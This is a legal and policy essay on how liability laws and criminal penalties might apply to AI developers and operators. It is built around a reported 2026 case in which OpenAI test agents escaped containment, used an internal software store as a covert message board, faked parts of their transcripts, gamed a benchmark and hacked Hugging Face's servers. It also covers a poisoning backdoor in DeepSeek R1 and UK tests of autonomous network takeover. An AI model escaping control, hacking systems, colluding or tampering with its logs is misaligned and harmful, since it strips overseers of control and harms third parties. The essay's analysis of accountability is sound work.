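Companies have to pay lawyers even when they win. If defending a suit over a break-in cost $3 million, Google's parent could cover it with about five minutes of its 2024 revenue, but a ten-person company that builds scheduling agents could go bankrupt. Investors who expect this will put less money into small developers, so a law that Congress passed because of OpenAI could end up protecting OpenAI from competition. Lummis's RISE Act would reduce this risk, but only for developers of systems that professionals use to serve clients.

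A new statute may also become outdated quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the AI principles and legislative ideas in a House task force's report, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The task force had published the report less than two years earlier. A detailed list of required safeguards could go out of date just as fast, though a general duty to take reasonable care would not.

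Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, published the week Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, objects that the bill would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" when they could be maintaining America's lead in AI. Every safety rule diverts time and money, so the objection depends on how much harm the safeguards would prevent, which the article does not estimate. The article also quotes the bill's definition of harm, which includes some kinds of "distortion of a person's behavior". This definition is a better target for criticism, because a company can test whether its agent breaks into servers much more easily than whether its chatbot distorts behavior. Hawley and Murphy's bill avoids this problem because it covers only hacking.

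Duball reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors in September that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that it was unclear which laws applied to harm from its chatbots. Companies selling shares have to disclose such risks, so the warning doesn't prove that lawsuits are slowing Anthropic down. Unpredictability is a reason for Congress to write a clear rule, but that rule could either limit liability or expand it.

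No major AI company appears to have published a position on the AI Agent Accountability Act. OpenAI came closest, though its statement did not commit it to anything on liability. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the company looked forward to working with Hawley on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

### Republican senators and the White House commitment

Most of the Republicans at the September hearing worried more about losing to China than about rogue agents. Rick Scott of Florida said that "we've got to continue to be competitive with AI" and warned repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears of the technology but stressed its uses in law enforcement and the military, and said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." In the remarks Roll Call reported, Scott and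 Ernst opposed anything that slows AI development and did not distinguish between negligence, recklessness and strict liability. Ashley Moody, another Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about incident reporting, so the party was not united against every new duty.

President Trump opposes federal legislation and has relied instead on a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which he and six technology executives signed on September 29. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

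The one-page document describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team must check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator must assess the controls independently, and an independent committee of the board must oversee the whole arrangement.

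These promises address much of what went wrong in July. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' improvised channel in May, and a team with the power to insist on a fix might have stopped the evaluation. But a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, during an internal test. OpenAI could argue that such a test is neither training nor deployment, though the promise to prevent hacking makes little sense if it excludes the riskiest tests.

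The White House announced no way to enforce the commitment, which also gives victims no money. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". When reporters asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond. Those agencies can pursue criminals who use AI, but a company whose agents hack someone by accident has probably not broken the federal hacking law.

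The commitment's supporters disagree about whether it is enough. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start" and that the text leaves room for later "laws or regulations". But David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but adds that it leaves other questions unanswered.

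The administration has since made the commitment more specific. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its AI task force told laboratories in October to report incidents. On December 3 the White House published the first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines will quickly show whether the companies keep their pledges. If they do, supporters of restraint will have better evidence that companies improve safety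 without the threat of lawsuits, although California's suit against OpenAI was already under way.

### Liability and innovation in manufacturing and medicine

Whether liability suppressed new products in older industries seems to have depended on how much it cost companies. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product liability, research and development, and innovation*, studied how American manufacturers' expected liability costs in the early 1980s related to their research spending and new products. Low and moderate liability costs went with more innovation, and very high costs went with less. Viscusi and Moore estimated that the average level of liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent, so a manufacturer that would otherwise have spent 2 percent of its revenue on research would have spent 2.3 percent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing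 processes, which makes sense if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

AI companies have so far paid little in damages for their agents' actions, so moderate liability might increase their research too. But nobody knows how high liability costs would have to be to reduce research instead, and a $2 billion disaster could push them past that point for all but the richest developers. The manufacturers' higher spending also doesn't prove that their products became safer. Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that, in theory, liability gives companies the right incentive if damages equal the value of the harm. That condition is hard to meet when victims cannot trace an attack or recover their repair bills.

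A study of medical implants gives much stronger support to critics of liability. In the 1980s Vitek, a Texas company, made jaw implants that each contained a few cents' worth of Teflon supplied by DuPont. Many of the implants broke apart in patients' jaws. After Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases that reached a decision but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defense. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed other suppliers at about the same time, and several large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

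*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patenting for implants with patenting for other medical devices before and after this surge in lawsuits. This method should cancel out trends that affected all medical devices, so it gives better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of companies. Patenting for implants fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices, while patenting for polymers did not change significantly. Congress responded to the lawsuits in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers of implant materials from most such suits.

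The laboratory in the debt-collection example resembles DuPont, because it sells a general-purpose input to a business that uses it for something risky. If laboratories had to pay for every accident, they might refuse to serve hospitals and other customers that bring in little revenue but could generate expensive claims. Small companies that build medical or industrial agents would then lose their supplier. The comparison is weaker for a model that breaks into computers without instructions, because the model itself may be defective, whereas patients blamed DuPont for an ordinary material that another company had used badly. The study also weakens the argument about America's lead in AI, because the suppliers kept innovating at about the same rate and the damage fell on their customers' products.

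Lawsuits over finished devices had a narrower effect. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined records of lawsuits with records of new products from leading device companies. After a lawsuit, both the companies being sued and others selling the same type of device introduced fewer new products. They found no decline in new products of other types and no slowdown in patenting. Companies apparently kept inventing but became more reluctant to sell new devices of the type that drew lawsuits. The study does not show whether the missing devices would have helped or harmed patients. Similarly, a wave of lawsuits over hacking by AI agents might delay agents with broad access to networks without affecting agents that only edit documents.

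Limiting liability can reduce innovation too. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell in states that limited doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who face lawsuits will pay for equipment that makes mistakes less likely. Companies that run agents may similarly pay for monitoring tools and more secure test environments if they are liable for break-ins, so liability could create a market for startups as well as burden them.

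### The 1994 limit on suits over small aircraft

Small-aircraft manufacturing is the standard American example of an industry that lawsuits nearly destroyed. Manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. In 1994, Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and by 2000 the industry was delivering about 2,800 aircraft a year.

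This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. Deliveries roughly tripled but remained far below their peak. The economy also grew strongly in the late 1990s, and before 1994 manufacturers had suffered from recession, high interest rates and competition from the many used planes on the market. Comparing deliveries before and after the law therefore cannot show how much of the recovery the law caused.

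A manufacturer's liability for a plane ends on a known date, so economists could better test the law's effect on safety by comparing the same kinds of aircraft before and after the 18-year limit. Accidents became less likely once the exemption applied, and owners and pilots took more precautions. The economists concluded that people are more careful when they cannot expect to recover damages from the manufacturer.

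That finding applies to operators. If the laboratory always paid for what its agent did, the debt-collection firm would have less reason to limit the agent's access or read its logs. The ARCH Act would partly create this problem for the disasters it covers, because it exempts operators from its strict liability. The finding doesn't apply to the hospital, which did not choose the agent and cannot supervise it. Congress made a similar distinction in its 1994 law, which limits claims by people aboard an aircraft but still lets someone on the ground sue the manufacturer of an old plane that injures them. The law is therefore a poor precedent for taking away the claims of bystanders such as Hugging Face.

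### Malpractice liability and patient safety

Studies of doctors give some support to the view that liability does little for safety, which would make its costs harder to justify. One of the best, published by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber in 2019, examined care at US military hospitals, where active-duty members of the military could not sue over their treatment but their relatives could sue over their own treatment there. Frakes and Gruber found that removing the right to sue reduced spending on hospital patients by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to their health. Doctors who feared lawsuits had apparently been ordering care that did patients little good.

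In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and the quality of care. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between the risk of a lawsuit and death rates. But in 2022, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black examined five states that limited malpractice damages in the 2000s and found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common there than in other states. The increase was gradual, which suggests that some studies could miss it by ending too soon.

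Malpractice law may fail to deter doctors partly because so few victims use it. In the 1980s, Harvard researchers reviewed about 30,000 patient records from New York hospitals and found that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries had led to a claim. Most doctors also pay insurance premiums that depend little on their own record. Liability could likewise fail to deter AI developers if victims cannot find out whose agent attacked them and insurers charge every developer the same.

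Doctors are a bad comparison in other ways. A doctor treats one patient at a time and often has to act on uncertain symptoms, while an AI company can fix a fault in every copy of its agent at once. Patients can also choose among doctors and ask about risks. An AI company's version of defensive medicine might be an agent that asks permission before every step, which would annoy users without making break-ins much less likely. Congress can reduce that danger by keeping liability for hacking separate from liability for bad advice, as Hawley and Murphy's bill already does.

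### Competition from China

The argument that liability would help China depends on whether Chinese developers could escape it, and legally many could not. The CFAA already covers someone abroad who damages American computers, and an amendment to it would probably have the same reach. The AI LEAD Act explicitly covers foreign developers. A Chinese company that sold agents to American businesses would therefore owe the same duties as OpenAI. An American developer that moved to Singapore would also still owe them unless it gave up its American customers.

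Victims would still need a court with power over the foreign company. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that a New Jersey worker who had lost four fingers in an English company's machine could not sue the company in New Jersey, even though its American distributor had sold the machine there. The company had not aimed its business at that state in particular. Under a federal statute, a court can often count a foreign company's dealings with the whole country, which gives a federal claim an advantage over a state tort claim.

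A judgment is worth little if the victim cannot collect it. Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments, and the two countries have no extradition treaty, so an executive who stays in China would not fear an American prison term. American courts have more leverage over companies that want access to the American market. In 2009, homeowners began suing Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese company whose drywall had given off corrosive gases in their houses. Taishan ignored the early proceedings and later withdrew from them. In 2014, a federal judge barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part. In 2019, ten years after the first suits, Taishan and related companies agreed to pay the homeowners $248 million.

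This leverage mostly disappears with open-weight models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model for free in January 2025. If the debt-collection firm downloads such a model to build its agent, the developer may have no American revenue to lose. A court could order Hugging Face and other American sites to remove the files, but copies would remain elsewhere. Duties that fall only on developers would therefore bind American companies but not some of their Chinese competitors.

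Duties on operators don't have this defect. The firm and its bank account are in the United States, so a rule against recklessly running an agent would apply whether the agent was built on OpenAI's model or DeepSeek's. The AI LEAD Act would go further and make the firm liable in place of a foreign developer that the hospital cannot reach. A free foreign model would then be more expensive than it looked, because the firm would have nobody to share the damages with. The European Union's new product liability directive similarly makes importers liable for defective products from manufacturers outside the EU.

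American businesses have other reasons to be wary of Chinese models. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood describe a researcher who planted text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek later trained R1 on the text, which gave the researcher a hidden way around the model's safeguards. The three wrote the brief for the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's AI agenda, and they argue that security worries are a major reason companies and government agencies hesitate to use agents. They recommend stronger security standards and do not propose liability. But if they are right, careless developers are already slowing American adoption, and a rule that made agents safer could speed it up.

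Scott and Ernst are concerned about more than sales in the United States, because they want American laboratories to develop the best models first. The cost of safeguards is unlikely to decide whether they do. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September, and an $8 million safeguard would cost less than 0.03 percent of that. Delay would matter more, because a rival only months behind could catch up if every major test had to wait several months for lawyers' approval. But accidents also cause delays. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face attack and Florida's request for a court order. Ernst's point about the military is also less worrying than it seems, because contractors already have a defense against many product liability suits when they build equipment to precise government specifications.

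The China argument is therefore persuasive against a law that burdens only developers, particularly one that makes them strictly liable for models they publish. It is much less persuasive against liability for operators, or against a duty that developers can meet by testing their agents securely.

### Whether a recklessness standard spares careful companies

Supporters of Hawley and Murphy's bill can answer many of these objections by pointing to its recklessness standard. A company that tests its agents in a secure environment, investigates alerts and stops when something goes wrong has not consciously disregarded a risk. The risk must also be unjustifiable, so a jury can consider the agent's benefits. The developer in the opening example could keep its agent on the market once it had bought the safeguard, and the public would still get the $30 million of benefits.

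This reply works for operators if the bill makes them liable only for recklessness, but it fails for developers if the published summary is accurate, because they would face a negligence standard. Careful companies should in theory be safe under that standard too, but juries may misjudge them after an accident. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who did not know whether a flood would happen said it should. Among others who were told that a flood had happened, more than half judged the city negligent for not taking the same precaution.

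A demanding standard also does not stop people from suing. DuPont was winning its implant lawsuits but still left the market, because the suits cost far more than its sales of the material brought in. A judge can dismiss a weak case early, but recklessness depends on what a company's employees knew, and establishing that often takes months of collecting documents and questioning witnesses. Congress could protect small companies better by requiring plaintiffs to identify specific evidence that the company knew of the danger before that process begins. Such a rule would also defeat some good claims, because the evidence is usually inside the company.

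Developers of open-weight models get the least reassurance. They know someone will probably remove their safeguards, so they cannot claim they overlooked the risk. They would have to argue that publishing the model was justified, and a jury would weigh benefits spread across thousands of users against the losses of one hospital in the courtroom.

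## Whether recklessness can be proved, and whether executives should face prison

A recklessness standard protects careful companies only if juries can distinguish them from reckless ones, which depends on evidence of what people inside the company knew. Under a law like the AI Agent Accountability Act, prosecutors could use the same evidence to send an engineer or an executive to prison. A new criminal law could not apply retroactively to the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack is the best-documented incident so far and suggests what each side would argue at trial.

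### The criminal and civil tests

Federal courts often borrow their definition of recklessness from section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code. A prosecutor using it would have to prove that the defendant consciously ignored a substantial and unjustified risk of the harm, and that doing so was a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation.

Recklessness may be easier to prove in civil cases, where a plaintiff can win without showing that anyone noticed the danger. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), consumers sued insurers for not telling them that their credit reports had led to higher premiums. The Supreme Court held that a civil defendant can be reckless by running an unjustifiably high risk that is either known or so obvious that the defendant should have known of it.

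Safeco won even though it had misread the statute, because the wording was unclear and its reading was reasonable. An AI developer could make the same argument about "reasonable safeguards" until courts or regulators explain the phrase. That defense has limits. In a 2023 case about false claims against the government, the Court looked at what the companies had actually believed, so an innocent reading of the law that a lawyer thought up afterward would not have protected them.

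### How large the risk was

The law sets no percentage for a substantial risk, and the harm doesn't have to be likely. A driver who races past a school at closing time will probably hit nobody, but a child could die, so a jury could still find the risk substantial. With AI agents, the most useful evidence is usually a safety evaluation done before the accident, because nobody wrote it with a trial in mind.

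The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, is evidence of this kind. The institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's design had undergone a security review, and the testers did not deliberately add a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

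Defense lawyers would point out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The test also measured ability, while a jury would want to know how likely an agent is to break into something when its task is to trace overdue accounts. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and software of its products. But if even one task in 100,000 led to a break-in, a company that ran a million tasks a year would cause about ten break-ins a year.

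A poor score does not prove that a model is safe, either. According to the institute's blog post, GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take over Zero Energy. Yet in July an agent running on that model executed code on one of Hugging Face's production servers by repeating a method another agent had found.

The institute's results came out almost five months after July, so they can't show what OpenAI knew then, but they will matter in the next case. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that GPT-6.2 Astra can hack, because the blog post says the company itself rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. It also had outside assessments. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra. In September, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*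 (Constantin, 2026) described how the model invented fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

Published results like these make it difficult for a rival developer with a similar model to argue that it could not have known what its agents could do. They prove less about the debt-collection firm. A government warning may help show negligence, because a careful firm might be expected to know about it. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need evidence of what people at the firm actually knew, such as an email in which one of its engineers passed the report on.

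The evidence about July comes mostly from OpenAI. Agents had already escaped to the internet in May and taken control of Artifactory, the internal software store, in June. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents working on an unrelated research task on May 26 also found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. A jury would probably accept that by the end of June there was a substantial risk of agents getting into somebody else's systems.

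The risk after the repairs of July 5 and 6 is more open to dispute. OpenAI had removed the agents' shared credential and blocked the paths they had exploited. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

### Who was aware of the risk

A prosecutor would look for evidence that people knew of the risk in incident tickets, alerts, chat messages and meeting minutes, and might offer a junior engineer immunity in exchange for testimony about a manager. OpenAI has published a useful outline of what its staff knew, but it doesn't identify any person or team.

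| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI says its staff saw or did | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission | Whom the team told, and whether it knew about the Hugging Face credentials |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Why they thought so, and whether they knew about May |
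| July 5 | Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and took it offline | Whether anyone considered the danger to other companies |
| July 6–7 | OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, and resumed its cyber tests | Who approved the restart, and what they had heard about the earlier warnings |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board on July 5 and 6. But its on-call responders had identified an improvised message board on June 27. Both statements can be true if the on-call staff never passed the warning on.

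No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's account of who knew what. METR's investigators had no mandate to check the company's investigation or the claims in its technical report, which they did not see before publication. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says they reviewed the period from July 7 to 13. According to METR's own footnote, the period began on June 26, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later. People made the decision to restart, and their messages would not appear in those transcripts.

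A prosecutor would argue that staff did not need to foresee the particular flaw the agents found next. Staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and were about to tell more agents to exploit software. OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the staff had found a hole and closed it. That is a good defense to recklessness if the staff sincerely believed the problem was fixed, even if the belief was careless. A message from July 6 predicting that the agents would find another way out could decide the case.

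A defense lawyer would cite a personal post by one of the outside investigators, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and ask how OpenAI's engineers could have expected something that surprised a specialist. However, a person can be surprised by how well hundreds of agents cooperated and still have expected some of them to escape. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day before OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, the company described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the staff who restarted the cyber tests already knew about that escape, their awareness of the risk would be much easier to prove.

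The agents' own records should be used with caution. METR estimates that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. According to 葉, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told senators that within as little as 12 months, models might develop a language humans cannot understand. An operator could then keep complete logs and truthfully say that nobody had understood them, though a jury might ask why it kept running agents whose reasoning it could not read.

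Some evidence from people may also stay secret. OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, which could let it claim that their communications are privileged. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so prosecutors could still demand the original alerts and question the engineers who received them.

### Whether the risk was justified

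A developer has to know what a model can do before deciding how to restrict it, so a jury would probably accept that OpenAI had good reasons to run ExploitGym without its usual safeguards. Restarting the tests on July 7 is harder to justify. Two days earlier, staff had discovered that agents controlled part of the company's own infrastructure, and a longer pause might have had no downside except delay.

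OpenAI has not explained why the tests resumed when they did. GPT-5.6 Sol came out the same month, and a prosecutor would search for messages connecting the restart to the release date, though nothing published so far connects them. OpenAI would have a respectable justification if it urgently needed the results to make the released model safer, but a much weaker one if it wanted to keep to a schedule.

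The jury could also consider whether OpenAI might have got the same benefit with less danger. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Leaving out those 198 tasks would have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat. But OpenAI published these figures after the attack, and it is unclear how much of this it had worked out beforehand.

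### Whether it was a gross departure from ordinary care

To prove a gross deviation, a prosecutor would compare OpenAI's conduct with ordinary good practice, which for AI agents is only now taking shape. An error that a competent team might easily make would not qualify. After the attack, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised businesses to list the tools, credentials and network access their agents have, give agents only the access they need, keep meaningful human oversight, and prepare for incidents involving agents. Advice like this will make a gross deviation easier to prove in later cases, but it cannot prove what ordinary practice was in early July.

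OpenAI's practice at the time is better evidence. It was already using automated monitors to read the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had concentrated on those rather than on research tests. It now says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Under federal evidence rules, plaintiffs generally cannot use later repairs to prove fault, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. But many courts admit a company's own analysis of what went wrong. OpenAI was also monitoring its coding agents before July, so that monitoring is not a later repair.

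OpenAI would answer that it took Artifactory offline the day it discovered the compromise, repaired it and reported the flaw to JFrog, which is not how reckless companies usually behave. Agents also escaped at Anthropic and Meta, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded in September that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. If nobody can contain these agents reliably, one company's failure to do so is hardly a gross departure. But later tests are harder to excuse, because any laboratory that now launches thousands of agents knows they may escape.

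### What a company knows

The federal rule that makes a company liable for its employees' crimes covers employees of any rank. For most serious crimes, the Model Penal Code holds a company liable only if its board or a senior manager authorized the conduct or recklessly tolerated it.

Neither rule settles what happens when no single employee knew enough to be reckless. In the 1980s a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once. The bank was required to report withdrawals of that size but did not. A federal appeals court upheld its conviction in 1987 and approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. Other courts have resisted this idea. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let employees' knowledge be combined to prove that a government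 contractor had knowingly made false claims.

It makes more sense to combine the facts that different employees knew than to combine their states of mind. A court could reasonably find that OpenAI knew about the message board, because its responders did, and knew that the tests were restarting, because somebody approved the restart. It is much stranger to find that a company *consciously* ignored a danger that nobody in it had recognized. If Congress wants to punish companies whose warnings never reach the right people, it would do better to require a working system for passing warnings on than to stretch the meaning of recklessness.

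The same problem affects civil suits under existing law. In California, a company pays punitive damages for an employee's conscious disregard of others' safety only if an officer, director or senior manager was involved, for example by authorizing the conduct. The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on June 27 would probably not count as senior managers.

Since the attack, OpenAI has begun sending its most severe alerts to staff at any hour, and it expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. These changes should make another attack less likely, and would make ignorance a much less believable defense if one happened.

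### When executives are personally liable

To convict an executive of a company's crime, prosecutors normally have to prove that the executive took part in it with the required mental state, but not that the executive was at the scene. Don Blankenship, who ran the coal company Massey Energy, had been receiving daily reports of safety violations at one of its West Virginia mines before an explosion there killed 29 people in 2010. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate safety standards, and he went to prison for a year. The appeals court approved an instruction that let the jury treat reckless disregard as willfulness.

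An AI executive who received regular reports of agents escaping and did nothing would be in a similar position. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's senior executives heard about the warnings of May and June before the attack.

Food and drug law goes further. Joseph Dotterweich managed a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. After it shipped mislabeled and adulterated drugs, a jury convicted him but could not agree on a verdict for the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943, ruling that his responsible share in the business that led to the shipments was enough, even though nobody had proved he knew anything was wrong.

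In 1975, the Court upheld the conviction under this rule of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and warned Park in a letter, but the problem continued. Park said he had delegated the matter to people he trusted. The Court ruled against him because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to use it, but it said that an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defense. Park was fined $250. In 2016, however, an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, even though the government agreed it had no proof that they had known the eggs were contaminated.

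Courts are unlikely to extend this rule to hacking without help from Congress. The food and drug cases involved misdemeanors, and the Clean Water Act, which also reaches executives, mentions any "responsible corporate officer". The CFAA contains no such phrase, and the Supreme Court is reluctant to allow convictions without proof of a guilty mind when a crime carries a long sentence. Murphy's promise that executives could face prison therefore depends heavily on the bill's wording. If the bill has no provision for officers, a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive was personally at fault. If it copies the Clean Water Act's phrase, a chief executive might face prosecution over a restart that nobody had told them about.

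Under the ordinary rule, prosecutors might find engineers easier to convict than executives. The person most clearly aware of a danger is often the engineer who read the alert, while the executives who decided how many people would watch the tests and how quickly the results had to arrive never saw it. Congress could avoid this by limiting prison to people who knew of the danger and had the authority to stop the agents, and relying on fines for companies whose managers arranged not to hear about it.

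### Objections to criminal penalties

Companies might respond to a criminal law by testing less, so that prosecutors find no alarming results in their files. Courts can partly address this through the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied it to a company that had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly likely to be true and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

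That would cover a laboratory that canceled a test because it expected a bad result, but not one that never thought of testing. The "should have known" standard in the published summary of the developer provision would cover both, and outside testers such as the AI Security Institute can tell a developer about risks it avoided looking for. A company could still write less down, or send every worrying message to a lawyer in the hope of keeping it privileged. A direct duty to test would be more reliable. Hobbhahn recommended requiring evaluations inside AI companies and preserving agents' reasoning, according to Roll Call, and Senator Warner has proposed mandatory testing of advanced models before deployment.

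Prison for negligence is harder to defend, because people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids, and "reasonable safeguards" gives an engineer little guidance. Negligence can lead to prison even when the technology is more familiar. In 1994, a contractor's backhoe struck an oil pipeline beside a railroad in Alaska, spilling oil into a river, while Edward Hanousek, the project's supervisor, was off duty at home. A jury convicted him of negligently discharging oil under the Clean Water Act, and a judge sentenced him to six months in prison, followed by six months in a halfway house. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1999, ruling that ordinary negligence was enough.

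Supporters of the bill can reply that many crimes depend on matters of degree. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1913, when it rejected a claim that federal antitrust law was too vague to support criminal charges. Drivers go to prison for recklessness although no statute lists every dangerous maneuver. But a reckless driver has noticed the danger, and that awareness is a kind of warning that a developer who merely should have noticed the danger never had. The objection therefore succeeds against prison for negligence but largely fails against prison for recklessness.

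Vague wording could also frighten security researchers. The AI Security Institute had to disable safeguards to learn what the Astra models could do, and private testers do similar work without a government's protection. Researchers cannot insure themselves against prison, as companies can against some civil claims. The requirement that a risk be unjustifiable would protect most careful tests, though perhaps only after a long investigation. An explicit exemption would be better. Congress could model it on the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research, whose criteria include whether the researcher designed the work to avoid harm. Such a test would protect a researcher whose well-isolated agent escaped unexpectedly much more than one who had ignored earlier escapes.

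The last worry is that prosecutors would choose their targets for political reasons. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general later seek higher office. Hawley announced his run for the Senate in October 2017, while he was Missouri's attorney general, and opened an investigation of Google the following month. Companies might be suspicious of that timing, though it doesn't show that the investigation lacked merit. Defendants seldom win claims of selective prosecution, because they must show both that prosecutors spared others in a similar position and that the prosecutors had a discriminatory purpose.

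Favoritism could also protect AI companies, since a president who has praised their self-policing might prefer that the Justice Department leave them alone. Congress could reduce both dangers by reserving criminal charges for federal prosecutors, requiring a senior career official to review each one, and giving the states civil powers only. A hostile state attorney general could then sue a company but not imprison its staff, and a friendly administration could not block every case.

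## How a liability law would fit with state law and federal regulation

Damages and prison sentences come after an agent has done harm. Members of Congress have also proposed rules that would apply earlier, including mandatory testing and letting the federal government shut models down. If Congress passed both kinds of law, a court would have to decide whether a company that followed the safety rules could still owe damages. Some of the proposals would also displace state laws, and victims currently rely on state law for most of their claims.

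### Acting before harm and after it

American law often combines liability with regulation. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and patients injured by the drug can often still sue. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that lawsuits work better for risks that companies understand better than officials do, because each company can look for its own cheapest precaution. He argued that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or victims probably wouldn't sue.

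People who put regulation first think frontier AI is a risk of the latter kind. No payment can compensate people an AI system has killed, and a developer may be unable to pay for a large disaster. A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a required test without waiting for a disaster, while the developer still has money. Victims may also never learn whose agent attacked them, but an inspector who can read a developer's logs doesn't need victims to find out first.

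Regulators can miss things too. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, yet it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If a license had depended on that test, the model would have received one. Most of the activity in July came from a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a license needed only for release would not have applied to it. Liability has the advantage of covering any harm an agent causes, including harm that no official thought to test for.

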